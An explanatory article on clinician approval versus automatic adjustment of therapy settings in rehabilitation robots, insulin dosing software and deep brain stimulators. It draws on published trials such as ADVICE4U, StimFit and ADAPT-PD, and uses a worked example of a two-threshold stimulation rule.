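# Clinician Approval and Automatic Adjustment in Medical and Rehabilitation Devices

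## Who changes the treatment: a person, a device, or both

Ventilators, insulin pumps, nerve stimulators and rehabilitation robots have settings, called therapy parameters, that determine how much treatment the patient receives. Examples are an insulin dose, a stimulation current, and the force with which a robot assists or resists a limb. Traditionally, a clinician chose these settings and adjusted them by hand after observing the patient's response. Many devices now contain software that takes measurements from the patient and calculates the next setting. The software can show this setting to a clinician, who decides whether to apply it, or the device can make the change itself within limits that a clinician set beforehand. Many devices use both methods.

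### One decision, three arrangements

*The development of an adaptive upper-limb stroke rehabilitation robotic system* (Kan, Huq and colleagues, 2011) describes a robot for people relearning to reach after a stroke. The patient pushes a handle forward towards a target on a screen while the robot pushes back to strengthen the upper arm and the muscles around the shoulder blade. The software picks one of three target distances and one of three levels of resistance (none, minimum, maximum), or stops the exercise so that the patient can rest. Sensors measure how long each reach took and how straight the hand travelled, and detect whether the patient compensated by twisting the trunk or swinging the shoulder out. No sensor measures fatigue or ability directly, so the software estimates both and updates the estimates after every reach.

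Kan and colleagues simulated a patient who could probably reach the farthest target at minimum resistance and whom the software rated 95 per cent likely to be unfatigued. The software chose maximum resistance and moved the target back to its nearest position. A person, the device, or both could then put such a decision into effect.

Suppose a rehabilitation robot's software proposes a new resistance on a therapist's screen. The robot keeps the old resistance until she responds, even if she is busy with someone else. She can accept the proposal, or she can override it by refusing or amending it. Software that proposes a change and leaves a clinician to apply it is an advisory system. This arrangement puts a human in the loop, meaning that a person must act before each change takes effect. Requiring approval protects the patient from bad proposals but also delays good ones.

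Kan and colleagues ran a pilot study with one therapist and one patient. The therapist agreed or disagreed with each decision, a researcher had the robot carry out her choice, and the patient reached again. The team did not want the finished machine to work this way, because asking a therapist for input takes time and interrupts the repetition that the exercise depends on. They also wanted one therapist to be able to supervise several patients at once, and eventually to send the robot home with patients, where no therapist would be there to answer.

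The robot could instead raise the resistance itself while the therapist watches, with a control that lets her restore the previous level. This is automatic adaptation, in which the device changes its own therapy parameters during treatment without approval of each change. The therapist is now a human on the loop, someone who sets up and monitors a device that makes changes itself, and who can intervene. If she does nothing, the new resistance stays in place, whereas before, the old one would have stayed. She also intervenes later than before, after the patient has made a few reaches against the higher force, and only if she notices the patient's trunk twisting.

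When a patient trains at home, the robot may raise the resistance on Monday and the therapist may not read a summary until the following Monday. By then the patient has trained at the higher setting for a week, and the therapist can lower it only for later sessions. *Unsupervised robot-assisted rehabilitation after stroke* (2024) concerns one robot for this kind of practice, the ReHapticKnob, which trains the hand and forearm and sets its starting difficulty from assessments made before training begins. Earlier trials had found it no worse than a matched amount of conventional therapy, but a therapist supervised those trials, so unsupervised use needed separate study.

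During that week the patient depends on what the therapist arranged in advance. She may have set limits, the highest and lowest values the robot may use when it adjusts treatment, and ruled out maximum resistance at home. The robot may also have a fallback mode, a predefined treatment it returns to when a sensor or the controller can't be trusted. The robot that Kan and colleagues built detects trunk rotation with light sensors taped to the back of a chair. If one came loose, a sensible fallback would be minimum resistance or a stop. The therapist's Monday summary comes from the decision log, a record of what the software proposed or did, how the clinician responded, and what treatment the patient received.

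### "Open loop" has two meanings

Closed-loop control is narrower than automatic adaptation. A closed-loop device repeatedly measures the patient, compares the measurement with a target value (the set point), and adjusts treatment to reduce the difference. The reaching robot does not quite fit this definition because its software selects the option with the best expected long-run result instead of holding one measurement steady. A robot programmed to keep the patient succeeding on eight reaches in ten would fit, since it would add resistance when the success rate was above 80% and reduce resistance when the rate was below.

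The term "open-loop" causes confusion because it has two meanings. In control engineering, an open-loop system has no feedback, so nothing measured at the output affects the next setting. Marks, van Rheede and colleagues (2025) use this meaning in *Principles of Physiological Closed-Loop Controllers in Neuromodulation* to describe a brain stimulator that delivers the same stimulation whatever the brain is doing. Much of the medical literature uses the term differently. In *Simulations for Mechanical Ventilation in Children*, Flechelles, Ho and colleagues (2013) call a system open-loop when the computer makes recommendations that caregivers may or may not approve, and closed-loop when the computer carries out its own recommendations. *Development and implementation of explicit computerized protocols for mechanical ventilation in children* makes the same distinction.

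An engineer would say that the robot that waits for the therapist's approval uses feedback that passes through a person, because measurements of the patient shape every proposal and the therapist's answer affects what the sensors pick up next. A ventilation specialist would call the same robot open-loop. The term "open-loop" can therefore describe a ventilation study with elaborate software or a stimulator that involves no software judgement.

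The meaning of "in the loop" also varies, though less. Marks and colleagues apply it to ordinary manual programming, where a clinician changes the settings and no software proposes anything. *The dawn of physiological closed-loop ventilation*, a 2020 review, uses "clinician-in-the-loop" only for decision support that proposes a ventilator change and needs a clinician present to make it. "Advisory system" is the less ambiguous term for this kind of decision support.

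### Fast changes by the device, slow changes by the clinician

Whether a device needs approval often depends on which setting is being changed. In spinal cord stimulation for chronic pain, for example, electrodes near the cord deliver electrical pulses. When the patient coughs or stands up, the distance between electrode and cord changes, so the same current activates more or fewer nerve fibres. The closed-loop stimulators that Marks and colleagues describe record the fibres' combined electrical response and adjust the next pulse to hold that response at a set point.

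Nobody could approve changes at that speed. The clinician chooses the set point, between the level at which a nerve response appears and the level at which side effects begin, and agrees limits on the stimulation with the patient. If pain relief is inadequate, the patient returns and the clinician revises these settings. A person therefore supervises the current (on the loop) but decides the set point (in the loop). Marks and colleagues, several of whom work for stimulator manufacturers, expect this division to reduce how often clinicians intervene, but not their responsibility.

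According to *Intuitive therapist robot patient physical interaction is worth a thousand words* (2026), many rehabilitation robots similarly leave the therapist as an observer. The few that let her act give her high-level settings, such as the movement speed or the percentage of the arm's weight that the robot carries. Therapists who are used to correcting a movement with their hands experience this as a loss of control.

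Mixed arrangements also appear in *Social robots in cognitive and speech rehabilitation for children with cerebral palsy* (2025), a review that classed ten interventions as therapist-led, nine as mixed, and two as fully autonomous or unspecified. In the mixed interventions, the therapist typically set goals and parameters, and the robot then guided the exercises or gave feedback by itself. With NAOTherapist, for example, clinicians personalised a plan and the robot ran the session.

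Whether a change needs a clinician's approval need not depend on how quickly it is made. A robot for reaching exercises could move the target automatically but require approval to raise the resistance. An accurate description of a device therefore has to specify, for each parameter, whether changes need approval.

### Classifying devices by how much they decide

Lyell and colleagues (2021), in *How machine learning is embedded to support clinician decision making*, tried to establish how much of a clinical task devices take over. They looked at products that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale, had approved up to February 2020. The devices had to use machine learning, meaning software that derives its rules from data, and to support clinicians in a task or decision. Since the FDA's databases offered no direct way to search for machine learning,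 the team searched the internet. They found 137 candidates and kept 59 approvals covering 49 different devices. Two investigators then read what each approval stated about the device's purpose and placed it on one of three levels:

- Assistive (23 devices). Device and clinician cover the same ground, and the clinician decides. Software that marks suspicious features on a breast scan, for a radiologist to confirm or dismiss, belongs here.
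- Autonomous information (12 devices). The device contributes something that the clinician does not also work out, such as a measurement of how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat, and the clinician uses it in reaching a decision.
- Autonomous decision (14 devices). The device supplies the decision, and either a clinician or the device itself acts on it. Most of these were triage programs that flag a scan with a suspected stroke so that someone reads it sooner.

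The investigators agreed closely on the levels. But they were grading the manufacturers' approved statements, and a hospital may use a device quite differently.

The count is also old. In *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Alshahrani (2026) found 1,614 authorisations on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices up to June 2026, 1,382 of them from 2020 or later. Some of those authorisations are for new versions of the same product, but proportions drawn from 49 early devices are still weak evidence about the devices now on sale.

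Few of the 49 devices in the sample dealt with treatment. Thirty-five helped with diagnosis, ten helped with triage, and only one recommended changes to a patient's therapy. Two devices carried out an action by themselves, but neither adjusted a treatment. One captured ultrasound images when the picture was good enough, and the other steered an X-ray beam.

Lists of AI-enabled devices lean towards devices that interpret data, partly because a device can adjust treatment without machine learning. The RNS System, an implanted brain stimulator for epilepsy that the FDA approved in 2013, stimulates when a feature of the brain signal crosses a threshold. Newer lists have the same bias. *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States* (Rowe, Stubbs and Rowe, 2026) classifies 104 of 1,357 FDA listings, or 7.7 per cent, as treatment planning and therapeutic support,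 a category that also includes surgical navigation and radiotherapy planning.

### Four questions in place of one scale

On the three-level scale, the reaching robot that waits for approval is assistive. The robot that acts while a therapist watches, the robot that acts alone at home for a week, and a program that only reorders a radiologist's reading list all count as autonomous decision. The scale records who makes the decision but not who carries it out. Lyell and colleagues partly made up for this by also recording which stage of the work each device automated, from acquiring data to carrying out an action.

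Other scales divide the work between clinician and device differently. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (2026) uses levels 0 to 5 and places the step from giving advice to carrying out delegated work at level 3. *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines* (2022), which explains the categories behind American billing codes, divides services into assistive, augmentative and autonomous. An assistive service only detects relevant data and leaves the interpretation to the physician. Lyell and colleagues use "assistive" more broadly, to include a device that delivers a complete finding of disease if a clinician has to confirm it.

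*Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* (2022) argues against simply dividing algorithms into assisting and autonomous. It proposes grading autonomy by who monitors and responds to medical events, whether a back-up exists, and the setting in which the algorithm runs. For devices that change treatment, four questions distinguish most of the factors that a single autonomy level combines.

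| Arrangement | Who proposes? | Who applies? | Who can stop it? | Who reviews it afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching robot, approval needed | Software | Therapist | Therapist, before it starts | Therapist, in the session |
| Reaching robot, therapist watching | Software | Robot | Therapist or patient, once it has started | Therapist, in the session |
| Reaching robot at home | Software | Robot | Patient | Therapist, a week later |
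| Spinal cord stimulator, current of each pulse | Device | Device | Patient, with restricted controls | Clinician, at visits |

A software suggestion can influence treatment even when a clinician makes the final decision. A therapist who sees "maximum resistance" suggested before she has formed her own view may simply accept it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion without enough checking, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Because of this bias, a high agreement rate (the share of decisions on which clinician and software chose the same thing) could mean either that the software is good or that the therapist has stopped checking.

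A person or device "applies" a change by making it take effect, even if someone else operates the controls. In Kan and colleagues' pilot, a researcher operated the robot, but the therapist's answer determined what it did.

A patient's power to stop a treatment can be limited. A patient with the RNS System can pause stimulation, but not alter it, by holding a magnet near the implant, unless the clinician has switched that feature off. Stimulation resumes when the magnet is removed. In the home version of the reaching robot, the patient is the only person in a position to stop the treatment, and may not know that reaching with a twisted trunk is a reason to stop.

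A clinician's review depends on what the device kept. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, want roles in clinical robotics defined clearly enough to show who initiated a task, who approved an escalation, who performed a rescue and who remained accountable. Device memory also limits review. Marks and colleagues report that the RNS implant holds 28 days of hourly event counts but only one or two days of time-stamped records. Unless the patient has transferred data in the meantime, a clinician who checks after four weeks can see the hourly counts but, for most of that period, not when each event began or how long it lasted.

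## Recommendations that a clinician applies

The software in an advisory system collects data, estimates the patient's condition, scores candidate settings and displays a proposal. The clinician then decides, someone changes the setting, and the effect takes time to appear. An early mistake carries through to the end, and after a delay at any step, the patient's condition may have changed before the new setting takes effect. One round takes weeks with insulin pumps. For brain stimulators, the software takes a couple of hours to do what can take a clinician several days by hand.

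### From glucose records to a pump setting

Many people with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make little or no insulin, wear a pump that delivers it under the skin. Three settings matter most. The basal rate is the background flow of insulin, in units per hour. The carbohydrate ratio is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit covers, and the pump uses it to calculate meal doses. The correction factor is how much one unit should lower a high glucose reading. All three can vary by time of day.

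DreaMed Diabetes' *endo.digital Platform HCP User Manual* (2023) describes software that proposes changes to these settings. It can divide the day into as many as 24 periods for the basal rate and eight each for the other two, so a clinician may have to review up to 40 numbers.

Once the patient's pump and glucose records reach the software, a clinician clicks a button to request a recommendation. The software analyses the previous 21 days and needs at least 12 usable days. If the patient wears a glucose sensor, a usable day has at least 67 per cent of the expected readings, or 192 readings for a sensor that takes one every five minutes. If the patient uses finger pricks, a usable day has at least three measurements spaced at least three and a half hours apart. In both cases, the day's records must also show some insulin delivery.

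If the clocks in the pump and the sensor show different times, even an accurate low reading can line up with the wrong dose. DreaMed therefore warns clinicians not to use the software if the patient has crossed a time zone in the past 21 days.

Next, the software discards readings that seem physiologically impossible, looks for patterns of low glucose (under 70 mg/dl) and high glucose (over 180 mg/dl), and examines each dose the patient took. When a patient takes a dose without recording any food, the software uses the pump settings to estimate whether they ate. If this estimate is wrong, the software could attribute a rise in glucose to the correction factor when lunch caused it.

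DreaMed does not publish the details of how its software turns these events into new settings, but it does publish the limits on each change. A proposed basal rate can differ from the current one by up to 20 per cent plus or minus 0.05 units per hour. For the carbohydrate ratio and correction factor, the limit is 30 per cent plus or minus one. The software also aims to keep the basal rate between 50 and 150 per cent of the hourly average the patient would need if half of their total daily insulin were basal. For someone who uses 30 units a day, that average is 0.625 units per hour, and the range is roughly 0.31 to 0.94. If this person's current rate is 1.0, the software may propose 0.8 when the glucose records support a reduction. Otherwise it leaves the rate at 1.0, even though that is outside the range.

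These limits reduce the harm that one bad proposal can do, but they also slow the correction of a badly wrong setting. Halving a basal rate of 1.0 would take at least three rounds. The percentage limit restricts little at very low rates. On a pump that moves in steps of 0.05, the software can raise a rate from 0.05 to 0.1, which doubles it.

The clinician then reviews the proposal. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for DreaMed Advisor Pro, an earlier product from the company, states that the physician can approve, reject or change the recommendations before issuing the new plan to the patient. The software must not send advice to patients without this review.

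Clinician review matters because the software takes no account of the patient's age, weight, illness, other medicines, unusual exercise or a recent episode of severe low glucose. If a patient took steroids, which raise glucose, for ten of the 21 days, the software may propose more insulin to deal with the high readings. If the patient has stopped the steroids by the time the clinician opens the proposal, the extra insulin could push glucose dangerously low. The clinician can't learn about the steroids from the records alone, so they have to know already or ask.

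The clinician also has to check what kind of pump produced the data. DreaMed has not tested the software with pumps that adjust insulin automatically, and the company says the software can't always detect when a pump was working that way.

Once the clinician approves the plan, the patient receives it through an app, as a file or on paper, and someone has to enter the new settings into the pump. The software calculates each change from the settings in the pump at the time of the upload. If the patient has altered a setting since then, reducing it by 20 per cent gives a different value from the one the software calculated. Judging the effect then takes another couple of weeks of glucose records.

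### Physicians disagree with one another

One way to test dose advice is to compare it with physicians' decisions, but this is difficult because physicians differ from one another. Nimri, Oron and Muller, in *Adjustment of Insulin Pump Settings in Type 1 Diabetes Management*, compared Advisor Pro with physicians on data from pump users who measured their own glucose. When two physicians changed the same setting, the sizes of their changes differed on average by 17.1 per cent for the basal rate, 14.6 per cent for the carbohydrate ratio and 23.9 per cent for the correction factor. The average differences between Advisor Pro and the physicians were 11.7, 10.1 and 25.5 per cent.

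So the software was at least as close to the physicians as they were to each other on two of the three settings, and about as close on the third. Nimri and colleagues concluded that it could be a useful tool. That seems fair, but agreeing with physicians is a fairly easy test when they differ among themselves. If one physician would leave a basal rate at 1.0 and another would raise it to 1.17, software that proposes 1.1 is close to both, but this doesn't show which rate is best for the patient.

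Agreement on the direction of a dose change is even easier to reach, because two prescribers who both lower a dose agree in direction even if one lowers it by 5 per cent and the other by 25 per cent. DreaMed told the FDA that, for patients who inject insulin instead of using a pump, its advice was as good as experts' advice in the "overall level of agreement in the direction of change", according to a copy of the record published by Innolitics. *Comparison of insulin dose adjustments* (2022), which also covers people who inject, again presents the software as a potentially useful tool for adjusting doses.

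### What happened to patients who received the advice

The ADVICE4U trial, which Nimri and others published in *Nature Medicine* in 2020, measured glucose instead of agreement. NextDREAM Consortium's *Nature Medicine publishes results reporting equal clinical outcome* (2020), the trial group's press release, describes 108 people aged 10 to 21 with type 1 diabetes. For six months they had their pump settings adjusted every three weeks, in one group with DreaMed's software and in the other by physicians at specialist centres. *Transparency and Validity of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pediatric Diabetes*, a systematic review, puts 54 people in each group. (*Utility and precision evidence of technology*, another review, counts 122 people randomised.)

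The trial was designed to show that the software group did no worse than the physician group by more than a margin fixed in advance (non-inferiority). It met that standard for the share of time that glucose spent between 70 and 180 mg/dl and for the share of readings below 54 mg/dl, which is dangerously low. HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over roughly the past three months, fell by 0.32 percentage points in the software group and 0.19 in the physician group. Only the software group's fall was statistically significant, but each result compares a group with its own starting point, so this does not show that the software did better than the physicians. The confidence intervals also overlap heavily (a fall of 0.08 to 0.55 for the software group, and from a fall of 0.49 to a rise of 0.11 for the physician group).

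The comparison was demanding because the physicians were diabetes specialists who adjusted doses every three weeks. The trial therefore supports using the software where specialists are scarce, although it did not test the software there. A charitable trust funded the trial through DreaMed itself. According to the release, 85 per cent of physicians in the software group wanted to keep using it. The release does not include how often they changed or rejected its recommendations, so it is hard to tell how much of the result was due to the software and how much to the physicians checking it.

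A newer trial had similar results in type 2 diabetes, in which the body still makes some insulin but responds to it poorly. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, a 2025 report on 149 adults, found that software-supported dosing was not inferior to treatment by senior physicians and did not increase adverse events.

Trials that compared adaptive advice with ordinary dose calculators have had less consistent results. *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses* reports a 12-week trial in 84 adults who injected insulin and had an HbA1c of at least 7.5 per cent. Half received weekly dose recommendations from an app, and the rest used a non-adaptive calculator. HbA1c fell from 8.6 per cent in both groups, to 8.1 with the adaptive advice and 8.5 with the calculator. The estimated benefit was 0.40 percentage points, with a confidence interval from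 0.05 to 0.75, so the true benefit could be large or close to zero.

Another adaptive calculator, ABC4D, made no significant difference to the time glucose spent in range. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomised trials, notes that participants accepted 78.7 per cent of its meal doses, compared with 93.5 per cent from the ordinary calculator, and cut the doses further when they did not accept them. The reviewers suggest that a lack of trust may have weakened the treatment. The patients may also have been right to take less. The trial can't separate these explanations, because the patients didn't take the doses they rejected and the effects of those doses are unknown.

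### Dose advice that goes straight to the patient

In those two trials, the advice went to the person with diabetes. Some products now on the market also work this way. A clinician sets them up, and the patient acts on each recommendation without waiting for approval.

The FDA cleared Dexcom Smart Basal on 18 November 2025 for adults with type 2 diabetes who take the long-acting insulin glargine U-100. The software uses sensor readings and the doses that patients have logged to recommend a dose each day (Dexcom, 2025). According to Innolitics' *Dexcom Smart Basal*, a healthcare provider must first prescribe it and enter the treatment parameters. *Dexcom Smart Basal* also lists a single-arm study, which has no comparison group, as the clinical evidence. As of 2026 the product was in limited release, and Dexcom states that a doctor must activate it.

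Smart Basal and Advisor Pro fall under the same FDA regulation, for "insulin therapy adjustment" devices. The regulation therefore covers both software that has a clinician review every proposal and software that has a clinician set the starting conditions. DreaMed's platform includes both kinds. A clinician must approve the main algorithm's recommendations, while the bolus calculator, which a clinician prescribes and sets up, calculates individual mealtime doses for people who inject insulin.

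A patient who takes a recommended dose is still a human in the loop, but usually can't exercise the clinical judgement that DreaMed expects from a professional reviewer. Without that review, patients can act on recommendations sooner. A daily dose recommendation would be useless if it had to wait three weeks for a clinic appointment, and most clinics don't have enough staff time to review every patient daily.

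DreaMed is also developing MODI, a product for use between visits. DreaMed Diabetes' *DreaMed's MODI Dose Guidance Solution (DGS) Demonstrates Glycemic Safety and Improved Control* (2026) describes MODI as a way to help patients and primary-care teams. The product is still investigational and is not for sale.

Hospitals have even less time, because a patient receiving insulin into a vein needs frequent checks and rapid dose changes. Advice from a few hours ago may already be out of date. The FDA has cleared EndoTool IV Cloud for this use. A correct dose recommendation does little if the nurse is with another patient, and ConsultantLive's *FDA Clears EndoTool IV Cloud for Inpatient IV Insulin Dosing Support* cautions that such tools can depend heavily on nursing workflow.

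### Why programming a brain stimulator is slow

In deep brain stimulation, a device delivers current through electrodes that surgeons implant in the brain. For Parkinson's disease, the usual target is the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure involved in movement. *Automated deep brain stimulation programming based on electrode location* (Roediger, Dembek and colleagues, 2022) describes how clinicians normally find the settings. They test the electrode's contacts level by level, raising the current at each level until symptoms improve, then raising it further until side effects appear. They look for the level that improves symptoms with the least current and has the widest gap between that current and the one that causes side effects.

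An electrode with eight contacts allows more than ten billion ways to divide the current, but a clinician can try only a few. The patient gets tired, symptoms fluctuate on their own, and the response to a new setting is delayed. In the trial described next, the team waited 45 minutes after each change for the effect to develop. At that pace, testing ten settings would take a full working day. Patients in the trial had spent an average of 28 days in hospital or clinic for stimulation-related treatment since their surgery.

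StimFit, which Roediger and colleagues developed, searches for settings on a computer instead. It uses scans taken before and after surgery to locate the electrode in the patient's brain, then simulates the electric field that a setting would produce. Models trained on more than 600 settings in 50 earlier patients predict how much movement would improve and how likely side effects would be. For each electrode, the software first scores 200 settings that deliver the current through one contact. It then starts from the best of these and spreads the current across several contacts in small steps. It keeps changes that raise the predicted benefit and rejects any setting whose predicted risk of side effects exceeds a limit chosen by the clinician.

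For a new patient, processing and checking take about two hours and 25 minutes, mostly without the patient present. The electrode's position, unlike glucose levels, hardly changes from week to week, so a proposal can wait longer for a clinician. The scans do not show the patient's symptoms, which turned out to matter.

### The StimFit trial

Thirty-five patients tried StimFit's settings and their clinicians' existing settings in random order, after a night without medication. Neither the patients nor the examiner knew which settings were in use. The examiner scored movement on a standard scale where higher is worse. The average score was 47.3 with stimulation off, 24.7 with the clinicians' settings and 26.3 with StimFit's. The 1.6-point difference had a confidence interval from 0.9 points in StimFit's favour to 4.0 in the clinicians', within the five-point margin the team had set for calling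 StimFit non-inferior.

That is an impressive result for software that used no observations of how the patients moved, especially against settings that specialists had refined over many months. But the patients were less satisfied with StimFit's settings, rating them 55 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 74 for the clinicians' settings. Only eight of 34 preferred StimFit.

Tremor probably explains the difference in satisfaction. StimFit can give weight to tremor when it searches for settings, but the team switched this option off to test what scans alone could do, and the software optimised for slowness and stiffness. Tremor improved by 62 per cent with StimFit and 70 per cent with the clinicians' settings. When Roediger and colleagues adjusted for tremor afterwards, the difference in satisfaction disappeared. They had not planned this analysis, so it suggests that tremor was the reason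 but does not prove it. Still, the case shows how software can score well on the outcome its designers chose while patients care about something else.

When the team first switched on StimFit's settings, six patients had immediate side effects, including muscle contractions, slurred speech and vertigo. The researchers lowered the current until these stopped, then ran the comparison. The trial therefore tested StimFit's proposals after a person had corrected some of them. An advisory system should work this way, but the result would not carry over to a device that applied the proposals unchecked. Three patients also developed involuntary movements under StimFit's settings, compared with two under the clinicians' settings.

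The trial covered a single visit at one hospital. It could not show whether StimFit saves time overall, because nobody had recorded how long the original programming took. Four earlier trials of image-guided programming reported time savings, but Roediger and colleagues judged three of them too small and the non-inferiority margin in the fourth too wide. *Reduced Programming Time and Strong Symptom Control Even in Chronic Course* (2021) illustrates the older method, in which software displays the electrode and its surroundings and a specialist picks the contacts.

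*Multiple input algorithm-guided Deep Brain stimulation-programming for Parkinson's disease patients* (Gülke, Juárez Paz and colleagues, 2022) describes another approach, which would catch a problem like tremor sooner. The software suggests a setting, then uses sensor measurements and a clinician's ratings of several symptoms to choose the next suggestion, until it settles on a final one. The search therefore takes the patient's response into account, but the patient has to be present throughout.

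More recent work is still at an early stage. D'Ascanio, Cani and colleagues tested automated choice of contacts retrospectively in 16 patients (*Advancing Deep Brain Stimulation programming in Parkinson's disease*). Mann, Noecker and colleagues (2025) have begun comparing another automated method with standard programming (*Initial Experience with a Crossover Study Comparing Automated Connectomic Programming*).

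### What the clinician needs to see

A clinician can correct a proposal only if the screen shows enough to find what is wrong with it, starting with the inputs. FDA rules for insulin advice software already require the labelling to describe the device's limitations and the types of data it needs, but a clinician deciding about one patient needs that patient's data. For a pump, the screen should show the dates covered, the days the software left out, and the settings it assumed were in use. It should also show how many events support each change, because DreaMed warns that a recommendation for a particular time of day may be based on only a few. A proposal to raise the 3 a.m. basal rate deserves more trust after high readings on ten nights than on two.

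The expected effect should be specific enough to check later. If the prediction is "fewer high readings before breakfast, with a slightly greater risk of lows at night", the clinician can weigh it before applying the change and compare it with the readings three weeks later. For a stimulator, the prediction should cover each symptom separately. A single movement score would have hidden the loss of tremor control that StimFit's patients seem to have noticed.

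Offering alternatives helps because the best-scoring setting depends on the priorities set in the software. StimFit lets the clinician change the weight given to tremor or the acceptable risk of side effects, then produces a different setting. If clinicians could compare two or three of these settings with the current one, they could choose the one that suits a patient whose main complaint is hand tremor.

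Confidence is the hardest thing to show honestly. In the trial, StimFit had to keep the predicted risk of side effects at or below 20 per cent, and 17 per cent of patients had immediate side effects. But the software proposed nearly the same current for everyone, between 2.3 and 2.5 milliamps, and the researchers took this as a sign that its side-effect predictions didn't account enough for differences between patients. A figure of 20 per cent can be about right for the group and still give a clinician almost no help in predicting which patient will get vertigo.

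## Devices that adjust treatment within set limits

A brain stimulator usually delivers the same current all day, whether StimFit or a clinician found the setting, but the patient's needs change by the hour. Many people with Parkinson's disease take medication several times a day. They become slow and stiff as a dose wears off, and when the next one peaks they may have dyskinesia, the involuntary movements that too much treatment can cause. More current would help when they are slow and stiff, and less would help when they have dyskinesia, but no clinician can be there to make each change. A device can adjust the current itself if it can measure which state the patient is in.

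### The parts of a control loop

Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues (2024), in *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy*, describe one such device, Medtronic's Percept PC. The electrodes that stimulate the brain also act as the sensor, recording the combined electrical activity of nearby cells. The device uses this recording to calculate the measured variable, the strength of activity in a narrow frequency band. Clinicians usually choose a band in the beta range (13 to 30 cycles per second), where activity tends to be strong when a patient is slow and stiff, and to weaken when medication or stimulation takes effect.

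The difference between this measurement and the set point is the error, and a control rule converts the error into a change in treatment. The actuator delivers that change. In a stimulator, the actuator is the circuit that generates the pulses, and in an insulin pump it is the mechanism that pushes insulin through the tube. With the stimulator, the new current alters the patient's beta activity, which the sensor then measures, completing the loop.

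Other factors, which engineers call disturbances, also alter the measurement. The device should respond when a dose of medication lowers beta activity, because the patient is better. It should ignore a heartbeat or a turn of the head, which can change the recording without any change in the brain. Both kinds of disturbance may look like a rise or fall in beta strength in the reading.

Limits restrict how much a wrong reading can change the treatment. They can apply to the number of treatments as well as their strength. The RNS System, the epilepsy implant described earlier, delivers at most five rounds of stimulation for each event it detects, and the clinician also sets a daily maximum.

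Marks and colleagues recommend deciding in advance when a device should leave automatic control and when it may return. In between, the device runs in a fallback mode, and the right mode depends on what the patient would lose without treatment. An adaptive stimulator for Parkinson's disease can go back to constant current. An insulin pump can go back to a programmed schedule of background doses, since a person with type 1 diabetes can't go without insulin for long. After some faults, the RNS System stops stimulating until a clinician reprograms it.

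An emergency stop lets a person end automatic control even when the device has detected nothing wrong. Participants in the Percept trial could pause the adaptive mode whenever they felt it was working badly. Pausing it restored their earlier constant settings, whereas cutting the current completely would probably have brought their symptoms back.

### A worked example with two thresholds

Some devices use a band in place of a single set point. Take an invented patient whose clinician has limited the current to between 1.8 and 2.6 milliamps, and has set thresholds of 400 and 700 on the device's scale of beta strength. Once a minute the device applies this rule:

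- If the reading is above 700, raise the current by 0.2 milliamps.
- If it is below 400, lower the current by 0.1.
- If it is in between, leave the current alone.

If a step would take the current past a limit, the current stops at the limit. The current starts at 2.1 milliamps. The patient's medication is wearing off during the first few minutes, and a new dose takes effect at about minute 5.

| Minute | Beta reading | Change under the rule | Current (milliamps) |
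|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 560 | None | 2.1 |
| 2 | 760 | Up 0.2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 830 | Up 0.2 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 810 | Up 0.2, cut short by the limit | 2.6 |
| 5 | 640 | None | 2.6 |
| 6 | 380 | Down 0.1 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 340 | Down 0.1 | 2.4 |

The gap between the thresholds prevents needless switching. With a single threshold at 550, the device would raise and lower the current every few minutes as readings varied between 540 and 560.

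At minute 8 the patient goes for a walk. His beta activity is still about 340, so the current should keep falling and reach 1.8 milliamps at minute 13. But walking disturbs the recording and adds 450 to each reading. The device measures 790, raises the current to 2.6 milliamps and holds it there for the whole walk. By minute 13 he is receiving 0.8 milliamps too much, the full width of the range, while his medication is working well.

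The extra current may cause dyskinesia. Those movements also disturb the recording, so the reading can stay high after he sits down. This keeps the current high and the dyskinesia going. The upper limit stops the current from rising further, but the rule won't lower the current until the reading falls.

In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, Busch, Kaplan and colleagues (2025) saw the current rise with movement in one of eight patients. It rose while the patient walked for 15 minutes and fell during the 10 minutes of rest that followed. They traced the rise in the signal mainly to movement. They suspected that dyskinesia could also raise the current and so sustain itself, but they did not demonstrate this. In *Diurnal modulation of subthalamic beta oscillatory power in Parkinson's disease patients*, smaller movements also had an effect, as turning or moving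 the head raised readings from the Percept implant above resting levels across patients.

The Berlin team made three changes for the patient who walked. They took the control signal only from the right side of the brain, where movement disturbed it less. They also lowered the upper limit on the current and required the signal to stay past a threshold for 3.6 seconds before the current could change. Such a delay filters out interference from a brief jolt better than interference from a long walk, so the patient still needs the clinician's upper limit on the current to limit the harm from a false signal.

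### Adaptive brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease

The main trial of this approach, ADAPT-PD, enrolled 68 people who were stable on constant stimulation. Clinicians found a usable signal in 57 of them (84 per cent). Some clinicians had checked for a signal before referring patients, which may have inflated the figure.

The trial tested two control rules. The two-threshold rule works like the example above, at a pace meant to match the rise and fall of medication. By default, the current takes 2.5 minutes to ramp up and 5 minutes to ramp down. The single-threshold rule is much faster, with ramps of a quarter of a second. It sends the current to the upper limit when the signal is above the threshold and to the lower limit when the signal is below it. This rule is meant to shorten bursts of beta activity that last more than half a second, which researchers have linked to symptoms.

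Stanslaski and colleagues explain how clinicians chose the current limits and beta thresholds for the two-threshold rule. The upper limit was the highest current that controlled symptoms with minimal side effects when the patient was off medication. The lower limit was the lowest current that still controlled symptoms when the patient was on medication. Clinicians then measured beta strength for 30 seconds at each limit, with the patient off medication. The reading at the lower current became the upper threshold because it showed the signal when treatment was too weak, and the reading at the higher current became the lower threshold. Clinicians then had up to two months to adjust the settings while patients used the device at home.

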